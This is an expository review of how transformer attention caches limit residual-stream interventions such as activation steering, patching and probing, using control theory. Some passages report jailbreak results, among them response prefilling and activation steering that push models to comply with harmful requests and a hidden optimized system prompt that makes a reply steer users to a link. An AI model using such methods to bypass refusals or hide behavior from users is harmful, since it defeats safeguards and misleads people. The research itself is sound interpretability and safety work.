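# Behavior Stored in a Transformer's Attention Cache and the Limits of Residual Stream Interventions

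## The residual stream, the attention cache and the ways to edit them

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. For every token it processes, it stores two sets of vectors, the keys and the values, in what engineers call the KV cache. Each new token draws on the stored vectors of all the tokens before it. Researchers who study or adjust a model's behavior from the inside usually edit the vector that the model is building up for one token, rather than the cache. Such an edit leaves the cache entries of earlier tokens unchanged, so how long its effect lasts depends on how much of the behavior comes from those entries.

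Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression...* while trying to change a model's persona. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 32 layers, a system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation) to play Nurse Reyes, a deadpan emergency-room veteran. A user then asked why a sourdough starter had died. As the model wrote its reply, a controller measured at every token how far the activations were from those typical of Priya, an anxious coding bootcamp graduate, and pushed them toward Priya at layer 24 or layer 28. The push had disappeared from the activations by the next token. The replies took on somewhat more of Priya's anxious tone but still included lines like "I'm a nurse, not a baker."

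Sun and colleagues compared each push with the change that followed it, measured from the pushed activations to those of the next token before its own push. In three of their four settings, the change was almost the same size as the push (a ratio between 0.98 and 1.00) and pointed away from Priya at every step. They describe this as a restoring force, but a simpler explanation is that the push leaves no trace. The next token starts from its own embedding and goes through the layers afresh, so without a trace of the push, the change would be roughly the reverse of the push plus the normal variation between tokens. The fourth setting fits this reading, because the push was much weaker there, the ratio rose to 1.64 and the direction was less consistent.

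The result covers only two late layers, and Sun and colleagues leave open what happens earlier in the network. In a small side experiment, a constant push at layer 28 did produce fluent text in Priya's manner, at least in the first 120 characters, but a push twice as strong made the text collapse into repetition. So an edit at the current token can change the text for as long as someone keeps applying it. Any lasting effect on later tokens depends on how attention works.

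### Layers, heads and the running total

A transformer turns each token in a text into a vector, called its embedding, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. GPT-2-small, for example, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. In each layer, attention heads (12 per layer in GPT-2-small) bring in information from other token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to the vector instead of replacing it.

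*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "residual stream" for the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers have added so far. Each position has its own residual stream. The current-token residual is the one at the position the model is now processing. After the last layer, a final matrix turns that vector into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

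Attention is the only step at which positions interact. Write $h_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$ as it enters a layer, and $\bar h_i$ for the same vector after normalization, which brings it to a standard scale. Each head has three fixed matrices that produce a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q \bar h_i, \qquad k_i = W_K \bar h_i, \qquad v_i = W_V \bar h_i$$

The head compares the query at position $i$ with the key at every position $j$ up to and including $i$. The softmax converts these scores into weights that sum to one:

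$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the key vector. The head then takes the weighted sum of the values,

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j,$$

and an output matrix maps $o_i$ back to the size of the residual stream. The layer adds the results of all its heads to $h_i$, normalizes again, runs the MLP and adds that output too.

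Attention adds up the values from all positions so far, weighting each one by the query and that position's key. The current token supplies the query, one key and one value. All the other keys and values come from earlier positions.

### The cache, prefill and decoding

The sums above stop at $j = i$, so no position receives anything from a later one. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics...* (Pakniyat, 2026) proves that appending a token to a text therefore leaves the old positions unchanged in every layer. The embeddings of the old tokens stay the same. In the first layer, normalization and the MLP work on each position separately, and the new token has zero weight in every old position's attention, so the old positions' outputs don't change. The same argument applies to each later layer. A model can therefore store old keys and values instead of recomputing them, and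 it gets exactly the logits it would get by processing the whole text again. The cache doesn't hold old queries because new tokens don't use them.

Generation has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel, fills the cache and predicts the first new token. In decoding, it processes one token at a time. *PrefillShare* (2026) describes a decoding step as a function that takes the latest token and the existing cache and returns the next token and the new cache entries. Nothing else passes from one step to the next. When Nurse Reyes's model begins its reply, the cache already holds keys and values for the system prompt in all 32 layers, and each generated token can attend to them in every layer.

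The attention cache stores a lot of data. In Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers with eight sets of keys and values in each, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 separate links to the 100 tokens before it, each carrying a vector of 128 numbers (Beckmann and Butlin, *Where is the Mind?*, 2026). *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey of cache management, puts the storage for a model of this size at roughly 320 KiB per token, or about 40 GiB for a prompt of 128,000 tokens.

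Keys carry one thing that values lack. The attention scores as written above take no account of word order, and many recent models supply it through rotary position encoding. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) describes how it splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The fastest pair turns by one radian per token and the slowest by a tiny fraction of that. If $R_j$ is the rotation for position $j$, the score depends only on the distance between the two tokens:

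$$(R_i q_i) \cdot (R_j k_j) = q_i \cdot (R_{j-i}\, k_j)$$

The cache normally holds rotated keys, but values are not rotated. Because the rotation depends on a token's position, a fixed vector added to every cached key is at a different angle to each one. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) calls arithmetic on rotated keys destructive and steers only the values.

The equations also determine which cache entries an edit to the residual stream can change. Changing the vector at position $p$ after layer $\ell$ changes the keys and values that the layers above $\ell$ compute for position $p$, and later tokens can attend to these. The entries for position $p$ at layer $\ell$ and below stay the same, as do all entries at earlier positions. In *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026), for example, an edit at a single position could alter that position's keys and values in layers 30 to 35 but not in layers 0 to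 29. Sun and colleagues' push at layer 28 of 32 could therefore write only to the last few layers of each generated token's entries, and to none of the system prompt's. A push in the middle of the network would write to more layers, but still only at the positions where someone applies it.

### Steering, patching, tracing and probing

Activation steering adds a chosen vector to the residual stream during a run. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) describes the usual method, which starts from two sets of prompts, one that brings out the wanted behavior and one that brings out its opposite. The steering vector $v$ is the mean activation over the first set minus the mean over the second, and the edit is $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Researchers commonly choose the layer by trying several on held-out prompts. *Topological Steering* (2026) notes that the edit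 often goes to the final token of the prompt, but others, including Sun and colleagues, repeat it at each generated token. Beckmann and Butlin report from earlier work on personality traits that steering works best in a narrow band of central layers and has essentially no effect in late ones, which is a further reason not to generalize from layers 24 and 28.

Two measures of an edit's effect come up repeatedly. KL divergence measures how far a distribution $Q$ over next tokens departs from a reference distribution $P$. It is the sum of $P(x)\log(P(x)/Q(x))$ over all tokens $x$, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The logit margin is the logit of one candidate token minus the logit of another, such as the logit of "approve" minus the logit of "deny".

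Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another run. If the output moves toward that of the second run, the activation carried something that the output depends on. Experimenters typically patch one layer and one position at a time, often the last token of the prompt, or sweep across many of both. *As X, Do Y* (Xu, 2026) used prompts that combine a persona with a task, on the small model Gemma-2-2B-IT. Copying the last-token vector from a persona prompt into a prompt without the persona reduced the median KL divergence from the true persona continuation only from 3.05 to 2.64. Xu also subtracted the persona's contribution at the last prompt token in layer 14. Words typical of the persona still appeared in 15 of 24 replies, compared with 16 of 24 with no edit and 1 of 24 when the prompt did not mention the persona.

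Xu concludes that the persona influences the reply through attention to the positions where the prompt describes it. This is an inference, because the experiment did not edit those positions, but the architecture allows few other routes. Once decoding begins, the persona text can affect a new token only through the cache and the words the model has already written.

Researchers use causal tracing, a form of patching, mainly to find where a model recalls a fact. They corrupt part of a prompt, usually the name of the subject, so that the model loses the right answer. Then they restore single activations from the uncorrupted run to see which ones bring the answer back. They normally test every layer at every position in the prompt, which produces a map with peaks at particular tokens and layers. Some editing methods use the peak to choose which layer's weights to rewrite. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues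 (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, found the peak unstable in GPT-2 XL, where three phrasings of the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris pointed to layers 16, 12 and 20. They tried only a few prompts, so their result is more a reason to be cautious about single traces than evidence against the method as a whole.

Linear probing reads a model's activations without changing them. A researcher records activations at a chosen position, typically layer by layer, and trains a linear classifier to predict some property from them. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present and easy to extract, but the model may not use it. Li (2026) faced this problem in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, with prompts in which a rule and a data field, such as an order's status, together determine a decision. Probes could recover the decision from tokens after the field before the model generated any output.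 But those tokens also held the field's raw content, which a probe can detect too. Li needed patching to determine whether the model's answer depended on the decision or the raw content.

### One vector or all of them

Writers use "residual stream" in two senses. Elhage and colleagues describe attention heads as moving information from the residual stream of one token to that of another, which implies that each token has its own. In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the term for the vectors at all positions together, and prove that these vectors, at any one layer, determine the probabilities of the next token. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) distinguishes the two in its notation, writing the state of one token as a vector of $d$ numbers and the joint state of $T$ tokens as a vector of $Td$ numbers.

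Claims that hold for the current-token residual can fail for the residual streams of all positions, and vice versa. Qasim and colleagues' result is false of the current-token residual at any layer before the last. Suppose someone makes the current-token residual after layer 14 identical in two conversations, one with Nurse Reyes's system prompt and one with Priya's. Layer 15 then computes the same queries in both, but the cached keys and values differ, so the residuals can differ again after that layer. An edit to the current-token residual also cannot alter what the system prompt has stored in the cache, whereas an edit to the residual streams of all positions during prefill can rewrite nearly all of it.

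After the last layer, the current-token residual determines the next token's probabilities, because the logits depend only on it. Setting that vector can therefore make Nurse Reyes and Priya produce the same next word. But the word after that comes from a new pass through the layers, which reads two caches that still differ. Control theorists call control of the next word output control, and distinguish it from controllability, which concerns the internal state behind later outputs.

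## Which internal states an intervention can reach

In control theory, a system's state is whatever an observer needs to know about its past in order to predict its future outputs, given the inputs still to come. For a swinging pendulum, the angle and the speed are enough. Pakniyat proves that the attention cache is a state of this kind for a transformer. Write $X_n$ for the keys and values of the first $n$ tokens in all layers and heads, and $w$ for the next token. Then

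$$X_{n+1} = \varphi(X_n, w), \qquad z = \eta(X_n, w)$$

Here $\varphi$ is the decoding step that appends the new token's keys and values, and $\eta$ gives the logits $z$ for the next token. The proof goes up the network one layer at a time. In each layer, the new token's residual stream depends only on its own value from the layer below and on the keys and values cached for that layer. Two conversations with the same cache therefore give the same probabilities for any continuation, as long as the text fits in the context window.

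Pakniyat also describes the cache as a minimal summary of the past, but the proof does not show that it is minimal. If nobody edits the activations, the text is also a state, and a far smaller one, because the model can rebuild the whole cache from it. After an edit, the text alone may no longer determine what comes next, because an edited run and an unedited run can contain the same words but have different caches.

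### What one edit can change

Suppose someone adds a vector to the residual stream at position $p$ after layer $\ell$ of an $L$-layer model. At that position, the edit can change cache entries only in layers $\ell+1$ to $L$. It never changes cache entries at earlier positions, regardless of its size or how much text follows.

A later position can change by attending to the altered entries at $p$. Its computation is unchanged through layer $\ell$, and it first attends to an altered entry in layer $\ell+1$. That layer computes the position's own key and value from its input, before attention adds anything, so the position's own entries can change only from layer $\ell+2$ upwards. But if the edit makes the model emit a different token, the next position starts from a different embedding, and from there on entries in every layer can change.

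| Keys and values at | Layers that can change | Edit after layer 28 of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| positions before $p$ | none | none |
| position $p$ | $\ell+1$ to $L$ | 29 to 32 |
| later positions, same text | $\ell+2$ to $L$ | 30 to 32 |
| later positions, from the first different token on | 1 to $L$ | 1 to 32 |

In the extreme case, an edit after the last layer changes no cache entry directly and can affect later positions only through the token the model emits.

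For a 100-token prompt in a 32-layer model, the cache has 3,200 combinations of position and layer, and an edit to the last token after layer 14 changes 18 of them. The other 3,182 are unchanged, including, in Xu's experiment, every key and value of the persona description. These counts don't measure influence, because the last token may matter far more than its share. Repeating the edit at every generated token alters more entries, one position at a time, and some edits do persist in practice this way.

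### Two tests from control theory

Control theorists ask whether inputs can move a state and whether outputs reveal it. For a linear system both questions have exact answers. Such a system has a state $x$ with $n$ components, an input $u$ and an output $y$:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t, \qquad y_t = C x_t$$

The system is controllable if, for any starting state and any target, some sequence of inputs leads from one to the other. Writing out $n$ steps gives

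$$x_n = A^n x_0 + A^{n-1}B u_0 + \dots + AB u_{n-2} + B u_{n-1}$$

The inputs can only add combinations of the columns of $B, AB, \dots, A^{n-1}B$ to the state, and running for more than $n$ steps adds no new directions. The system is therefore controllable exactly when the matrix $[B \;\; AB \;\; \cdots \;\; A^{n-1}B]$ has rank $n$, meaning its columns span all $n$ dimensions of the state.

Observability works the same way. Without inputs, the successive outputs are $Cx_0$, $CAx_0$, $CA^2x_0$ and so on. An observer can work out $x_0$ from them if and only if the matrix with rows $C, CA, \dots, CA^{n-1}$ has rank $n$.

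A system with two numbers is enough to show how an edit can control the output and leave the memory alone. The memory $m$ stands for what earlier tokens stored, and it keeps its value from step to step. The signal $r$ stands for the current-token residual. Each step discards the old $r$ and sets it to the edit $u$. The output is $m + r$, so

$$x = \begin{pmatrix} m \\ r \end{pmatrix}, \quad A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

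Here $AB$ is zero, and the two matrices are

$$[B \;\; AB] = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} C \\ CA \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first has rank 1 and the second has rank 2. Edits can't change the memory, though it is visible in the output. If $m = 2$, an edit of $-3$ brings the output to $-1$. When the editing stops, $r$ goes to zero and the output returns to 2, however many edits were made. Nothing in the system counteracts the edit, although a plot of the output would look as if something did.

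Now let each step also write a tenth of $r$ into the memory, which changes the upper right entry of $A$ from 0 to 0.1. Then $AB = (0.1, 0)$, the controllability matrix has rank 2, and edits can move the memory to any value. An edit of $-3$ lowers $m$ by 0.3 with each write. Seven writes bring it from 2 to $-0.1$, and the output stays at $-0.1$ after the edit stops.

The rank test doesn't measure the effort needed to reach a state. A single edit of $-21$ would bring $m$ to $-0.1$, as would seven edits of $-3$, but engineers often measure effort by the sum of the squared inputs, which is 441 for the single edit and 63 for the seven. In a language model, large edits tend to ruin the text, so a state that is reachable in principle may be impossible to reach with any edit that leaves the output readable.

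Finally, suppose attention gives the memory no weight, so that $C = (0 \;\; 1)$. Then $CA$ is zero in both versions of the system, so the observability matrix has rank 1 and $m$ cannot be inferred from the outputs. The output equals the edit at every step. An experimenter who looked only at outputs would conclude that the edit controls the whole system.

A transformer differs from this example in several ways. Its old cache entries never change, because any trace an edit leaves goes into new entries. Suppose the prompt left one entry with the value 2, and each of seven edited tokens appends an entry with the value $-0.3$. A head that weights all eight equally outputs about $-0.01$, so the old entry seems to have lost its effect. But at a later token whose query matches only the old entry, the head still outputs 2.

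In a transformer, the map that plays the role of $C$ also changes with every token, because each new query sets new attention weights. A cached detail can have no visible effect on a hundred replies and then determine the next one, when a user asks about it. The transformer's state grows with each token and its dynamics aren't linear, so the rank tests don't apply to it directly. The example also has no counterpart to the emitted token, which a transformer takes as its next input.

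### Forcing the next word

With a large enough edit at every step, someone can usually make a model emit whatever tokens they choose. The reason lies in normalization. Pakniyat shows that layer normalization, apart from its learned scaling and offset, projects every vector onto a sphere and discards its length. If $v$ is the direction of an edit and $\alpha$ its strength, then for almost any $v$

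$$\mathrm{LN}(h + \alpha v) \to \mathrm{LN}(v) \quad \text{as } \alpha \to \infty$$

In the limit of a large edit, the original vector $h$ no longer matters, even when the edit is made in an early layer. Each attention and MLP block normalizes its input, which limits the size of what it adds to the residual stream, so a large enough edit still dominates after the last layer. The logits then depend only on $v$, not the conversation, and producing the wanted token requires a $v$ that gives it the highest logit. A few tokens may have no such $v$. A token's logit is the dot product of its output vector with the final residual stream, so if that output vector is a weighted average of other tokens' vectors, its logit can never exceed all of theirs.

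The same limit may explain why strong steering degrades text. If the edit is constant and very large, the logits are nearly the same at every step, so the model almost inevitably repeats itself. This is consistent with the repetition that Sun and colleagues saw under a strong constant edit, though they did not test for the cause.

The forced tokens become part of the conversation, and the model processes them like any others. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) made each model begin its replies to 572 harmful requests with the single token "Here", without editing any activations. The share of replies that complied rose from 16% to 96% in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and from 4% to 93% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They judged compliance by substring matching, which is crude, but the difference is large.

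A version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct given adversarial training on its internal activations complied with none of the requests, even when its response was forced to begin with "Here". Activation steering still made it comply with 91% of them.

An experimenter can separate the effect of a steered reply's words from the effect of the altered cache by copying the reply into an unedited run and comparing what the model writes next in each run after the edit stops. If the continuations are equally likely in both runs, the edit had no lasting effect beyond the words. Any difference must come from altered keys and values at the edited positions or at positions that attended to them.

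### What an edited query can retrieve

Editing the current token's residual also changes that token's queries in later layers, which changes the attention weights on the cached values. This can make a head retrieve information from different tokens, but its output is still a weighted average of the values.

Because the attention weights are never negative and add up to one, the output lies in the convex hull of the values, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. For three values in a plane, the hull is the triangle with those values as its corners.

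Suppose the cached values in some head measure 2, 3 and 5 along a direction of interest. Whatever the query is, the head's weighted average of them lies between 2 and 5. An output of $-1$ requires changing a value in the average, and the edit can change the current token's own value, $v_i$. If $v_i$ becomes $-4$ and gets half the weight, with the other half on the 2, the output is $-1$. The three cached values stay the same for the next token.

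Not every point inside the hull is within reach either, because the query sets all the weights at once through the keys. Take three tokens whose keys are the single numbers $-1$, 0 and 1. With a query of $q$, the middle token gets a weight of

$$\frac{1}{e^{-q} + 1 + e^{q}},$$

which is never more than a third. No query can make the head attend mainly to that token. Real keys have many dimensions, which makes it easier to pick out one token, but a query with 128 numbers cannot set the weights of thousands of tokens independently.

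The limit applies to a single attention head's output, not to the whole model. The edit also travels directly up the residual stream, and MLPs can produce information that no earlier token stored. Steering toward Priya can therefore make the writing more anxious. An edited query may also shift attention away from the tokens that describe Nurse Reyes, but it cannot retrieve details of Priya's life that are not in the cache.

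Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, prove a related limit for a single attention layer. In their setting some tokens are given and someone can choose $k$ further tokens freely. Consider the output at a given token $i$, whose query is fixed. Let $y_i^0$ be its output without the free tokens, let $g_i$ be the sum of the exponentiated attention scores on the given tokens, and let $s_u$ and $v_u$ be the score and the value of free token $u$. The output with the free tokens is then

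$$y_i = \frac{g_i\, y_i^0 + \sum_u e^{s_u} v_u}{g_i + \sum_u e^{s_u}}$$

To produce a target output, the free tokens have to cancel whatever part of $y_i^0$ is perpendicular to the target. If $V$ is the greatest length that a free token's value can have and $\alpha$ is the highest score it can get, the free tokens can contribute at most $k e^{\alpha} V$ to the sum. The target is out of reach if

$$\lVert y_{i,\perp}^0 \rVert > \frac{k\, e^{\alpha}\, V}{g_i}$$

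The right-hand side grows with the number of free tokens and shrinks as the given tokens receive more attention. The inequality also covers an edit at one earlier position. In the first layer above the edit, a later token's query is unchanged and only one entry in its attention sum differs, so $k = 1$. A long prompt makes $g_i$ larger, so that one entry can have less effect. It is unclear how often this matters, because $e^{\alpha}$ can be very large and the bound assumes the best possible choice of free tokens. The inequality doesn't cover the edited token, because its own query changes.

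### What control-theoretic studies count as the state

Several groups have applied control theory to language models, and *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) surveys work on prompts, parameter edits and activations. The results are hard to compare because the groups mean different things by "state".

Bhargava and colleagues define the state as the sequence of tokens so far and the input as a short prompt. They call an output reachable if some prompt makes the model produce it, excluding the trivial solution of typing the output in directly. A model is output controllable if every output is reachable from every starting text. Since nobody can test that, they measure how often a prompt of at most $k$ tokens produces a given target.

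*What's the Magic Word? A Control Theory of LLM Prompting* describes a search for prompts of up to 10 tokens that, when placed before a Wikipedia passage of 8 to 32 tokens, make a chosen token the most likely continuation. When the target was the token that really came next, the search succeeded more than 97% of the time in Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b. When the target was among the 75 tokens that the model had considered most likely, it succeeded at least 85% of the time. When targets were drawn evenly from the whole ranking, including tokens that the model considered extremely unlikely, it succeeded 46% of the time in Falcon-7b. These figures are lower limits on how often such a prompt exists, because the search can miss one.

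Because the prompt comes before the passage, every token of the passage can attend to it, and the prompt can change the passage's keys and values in every layer except the first. An edit at the last token cannot change the keys and values of earlier tokens. Pakniyat criticizes the framework for appending the input to the existing text in its definition of the system but making it part of the starting text elsewhere. The difference matters because an appended prompt leaves all the existing cache entries unchanged. The experiments also stop after one output token, so they measure output control and show little about where the conversation would go next.

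In *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024) study observability, which is whether someone who sees a model's output can determine its state. They define the state as a sliding window of recent tokens and call the activations the model's "mental state". Without hidden text, the problem is almost trivial, because once the model has filled the window with its own words, anyone who has read those words knows the state. A hidden system prompt changes this, because it stays in front of the window and the user never sees it.

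To measure the effect, they tried 100 one-token system prompts and had the model always pick its most likely token. Even after 100 generated tokens, the largest group of system prompts with identical replies made up 35% of the total in GPT-2 and 20% in LLaMA-2-7B. A one-token system prompt is much less likely to affect a reply than a page about Nurse Reyes, so these results are weak evidence about detailed personas. The results also depend on the user prompt. When it was optimized to make the system prompts distinguishable, the largest group in GPT-2 fell to about 1%.

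Liu and colleagues also built a hidden prompt whose effect appears only later in the response. They optimized a vector, which need not correspond to any word, to replace the system prompt of LLaMA-2-7B. When a user asked whether large language models are dangerous, the model began with the same harmless sentence it gave under an ordinary system prompt. Its next sentence sent the user to a link. The caches under the two prompts already differed during the first sentence, which someone with access to the activations could in principle have detected, even though the text was identical.

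Other authors treat the layers of the network as time steps, so the state is the last token's residual stream and the cache is treated as fixed. Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, make this assumption explicit by freezing the vectors of all other tokens. They approximate each layer of a GPT-2 model by a linear map that holds near a given prompt, then reduce the whole system to 32 dimensions. The reduced model predicts how much a small push at each layer shifts the last token's score for a concept such as toxicity or irony. In GPT-2-large, the predicted and measured rankings of the layers had rank correlations of 0.99 or 1.00 on all the datasets they display. In the smallest GPT-2, the average was 0.77.

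This is a good account of what a small edit does to the current readout. For the next token, however, the surroundings differ because the cache includes the entries that the edit changed. The study also covers only three sizes of one old model family, so the improvement with size may not hold in newer models.

Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, use a similar approximation to design edits. Their method, the linear quadratic regulator, chooses the edits that minimize a weighted sum of squared errors and squared edit sizes. They edit only the final token's activations, at all layers, and plan only for the next token, repeating the method at each new one. They report better control of toxicity, truthfulness and refusal than earlier steering methods, so this narrow definition of the state can still give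 useful results.

In their model, an edit can add any vector to the state, so $B$ is the identity matrix and the controllability matrix has full rank from the start. The only open question is how much control effort each edit requires. If the state also includes the cache, the same edits can no longer reach most of it, so a claim that a language model is controllable means little unless it defines the state.

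Terms from control theory can also mislead. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) shows that common steering methods act as proportional controllers, which push in proportion to the current error and leave a lasting "steady-state error". Its method adds an integral term, which accumulates past errors, and a derivative term, which prevents overshooting. In an untrained network of 150 layers and in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the integral term removed most of the remaining error. This error persists from layer to layer, not from one generated token to the next, so the results don't show that an integral term would help with Nurse Reyes, whose persona returned after every push.

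An integral controller, which accumulates errors over tokens, would not solve the problem either. In the two-number system without writes, with $m = 2$ and a target output of $-1$, it would settle on an edit of $-3$. This edit would eliminate the output error but leave the memory at 2, so the output would return to 2 as soon as the controller stopped.

Moon (2025), in *From Black-Box to White-Box*, measures how easily inputs excite each neuron and how strongly each neuron affects the output in two feedforward networks with four and six hidden neurons. These networks keep no memory from one input to the next, so Moon sets $A = 0$. Applying the method to a language model would require a nonzero $A$, because the cache carries information forward.

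Mishra and colleagues prove that, with probability one, no prompt can put a model into the same internal state as steering does. There are only countably many prompts, so they produce only countably many points in a continuous activation space, and adding a steering vector almost never lands exactly on another of these points. The proof covers random vectors and the usual difference of two means. It also covers a vector designed to match another prompt's activation at one position, since the match then fails at the next position. The result requires a smooth activation function in the MLPs, such as GELU.

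The proof requires exact equality, so two activations that differ only in the tenth decimal place count as different, even if the model behaves identically with both. It also assumes real numbers of unlimited precision, whereas actual models round their numbers. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close a prompt could come to matching steered activations, but their experiments suggest that the distances are not tiny. In three models with at most about a billion parameters, they tried every token in the vocabulary at each position to find one that would reproduce the activations. This search recovered the original prompt from unsteered activations but failed at the first token for all the steered ones.

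Choosing the closest token at each position instead usually recovered the original prompt. This is expected from an edit at a single layer, because with the text fixed, everything up to that layer stays the same, and the activation there is the original one plus the steering vector.

They also tried to imitate steering with examples in the prompt. They put up to 64 harmful requests, each with a compliant answer, before a new request and compared the model's activations with those of a run steered away from refusal. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct often complied, much as it did under steering, but its activations were further from the steered ones than without any examples.

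## Does the cache hold anything the residual stream lacks?

Two papers from spring 2026 give opposite answers. Qasim and colleagues conclude that the cache is entirely redundant, because a program can rebuild every key and value from the residual streams. Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, conclude that the cache carries an error that no edit to the residual stream can repair. The cache can be redundant and still carry such an error, because a running model reads the stored keys and values even if a program could recompute them. However, some of the evidence for each conclusion is weaker than it looks.

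### Rebuilding the cache

The proof of redundancy is short. At position $p$ and layer $\ell$, the rotated key and the value both come from the normalized residual stream:

$$k_p^{(\ell)} = R_p\, W_K^{(\ell)}\, \bar h_p^{(\ell)}, \qquad v_p^{(\ell)} = W_V^{(\ell)}\, \bar h_p^{(\ell)}$$

The matrices are fixed and the position is known, so anyone who has the residual stream entering layer $\ell$ can recompute the stored entry. If they use the same operations in the same order, the result matches to the last bit.

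Qasim and colleagues tested this on six models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters. They captured the residual streams entering each layer on a 24-token prompt, recomputed the keys and values from them, and compared the results with the cache. The two matched exactly in every layer where tokens can attend to the whole text. They then asked each model to explain why the sky is blue, once with a cache and once reprocessing the entire text at each step. All six models produced the same 30 tokens both ways, though they took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long without the cache.

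Gemma 3-4B was a partial exception. In 29 of its 34 layers, tokens attend only to a sliding window of recent text. The rebuilt values matched in those layers, but the rebuilt keys did not. When the model ran on rebuilt entries, its score on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test with four options, fell from 49.2% to 25.0%, which is no better than guessing. Qasim and colleagues attribute the failure to their simple reconstruction, which ignores how these layers number positions and mask out distant text. The same model produced 30 identical tokens when it reprocessed the text normally, so the reconstruction code is a more likely cause than missing information.

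In a patching experiment, they gave SmolLM2-135M the question "What language is spoken in France?" and replaced its residual stream at one layer with the one from a run on "What is the capital of Australia?" The model answered "Canberra". The KL divergence from the Australia run was exactly zero, whichever of the 30 layers they patched. Qwen2.5-0.5B gave the same result at all 24 layers.

The swap covers all positions, so the layers above it receive the same inputs as in the Australian run. They recompute their keys and values from those inputs with the same weights, so their outputs must also be the same, and any other result would have meant a bug. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much of an answer depends on any single position. In *As X, Do Y*, the patch covered only the last token, and most of the divergence remained.

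The zero also applies to only one prediction. If the swap replaced the vectors entering layer 15 and the model then kept decoding with its cache, the next token would read Australian entries from layer 15 upwards but French entries in the layers below.

### One vector per token or one per layer

Qasim and colleagues use their proof to design KV-Direct, which saves memory by discarding old cache entries and rebuilding them from a stored residual vector. They state that a single vector per token is enough for all layers, so Gemma 3-4B would store 5 KB per token instead of 136 KB.

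The proof does not support this. The residual stream entering layer 10 gives the keys and values of layer 10. The keys and values of layer 11 require the residual stream entering layer 11, which includes what layer 10's attention heads brought in from earlier tokens and what its MLP added. Computing that stream requires running all of layer 10, using the layer-10 keys and values of all the earlier tokens. Computing the keys and values of every higher layer means running the upper part of the network over the whole text again. Recovering those of layers 1 to 9 is harder still, because no fixed projection produces them from the layer-10 vector.

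Only a vector from the bottom of the network could be used to rebuild the cache at every layer. That vector is the token's embedding, which the program can look up if it knows the token. So if one vector per token is enough, the text is enough too, and the program must process the whole conversation again to rebuild the cache.

Qasim and colleagues calculate a much smaller amount of computation, two matrix multiplications per layer plus a normalization and a rotation. This assumes a stored vector for each layer, as in their pseudocode. But in Gemma 3-4B, 34 vectors of 5 KB take 170 KB per token, more than the cache they replace. By the dimensions the paper lists, storing one vector per layer would take more memory than the cache in five of its six models and half as much in the sixth, Qwen3-0.6B.

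Engineers had already used the redundancy to serve models more efficiently. In *Fast State Restoration in LLM Serving with HCache*, Gao, Chen and Shu (2024) save the residual stream, one vector per layer, between a user's requests and project it back into keys and values when the user returns. In models where every query head has its own keys and values, this halves the data to load. It also takes at most a sixth of the computation needed to process the text again, because the attention and MLP steps don't have to run.

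Tomar, Hooper and colleagues (2025), in *XQuant*, go further and rebuild the keys and values at every generated token from stored layer inputs. They explain that the memory saving disappears in many newer models, where several query heads share one set of keys and values, making the cache smaller. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers in each layer's input per token but only 2,048 in the key and value together, so storing the plain input would double the memory. Tomar and colleagues avoid this by compressing the input before storing it.

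A single layer's cache entry holds less information than the residual stream vector it came from. Projecting 4,096 numbers down to 2,048 discards at least half of the dimensions, so nobody could recover the vector from that entry alone.

### Rounding errors in the cache

Chodavarapu and Xu compare cached and uncached text in FP16, a common 16-bit number format. In exact arithmetic, the order in which a program adds numbers makes no difference. FP16 keeps only about three significant digits, so the order can matter. Between 2,048 and 4,096, for example, FP16 can represent only even whole numbers, which gives

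$$(2048 + 1) + 1 = 2048, \qquad 2048 + (1 + 1) = 2050$$

Processing one new token against a cache uses different routines from processing a whole text at once, and these routines can add numbers in different orders. The resulting keys and values may therefore differ in their last digits. A cached run keeps the keys and values it first computed for the rest of the text, while an uncached run recomputes them at every step.

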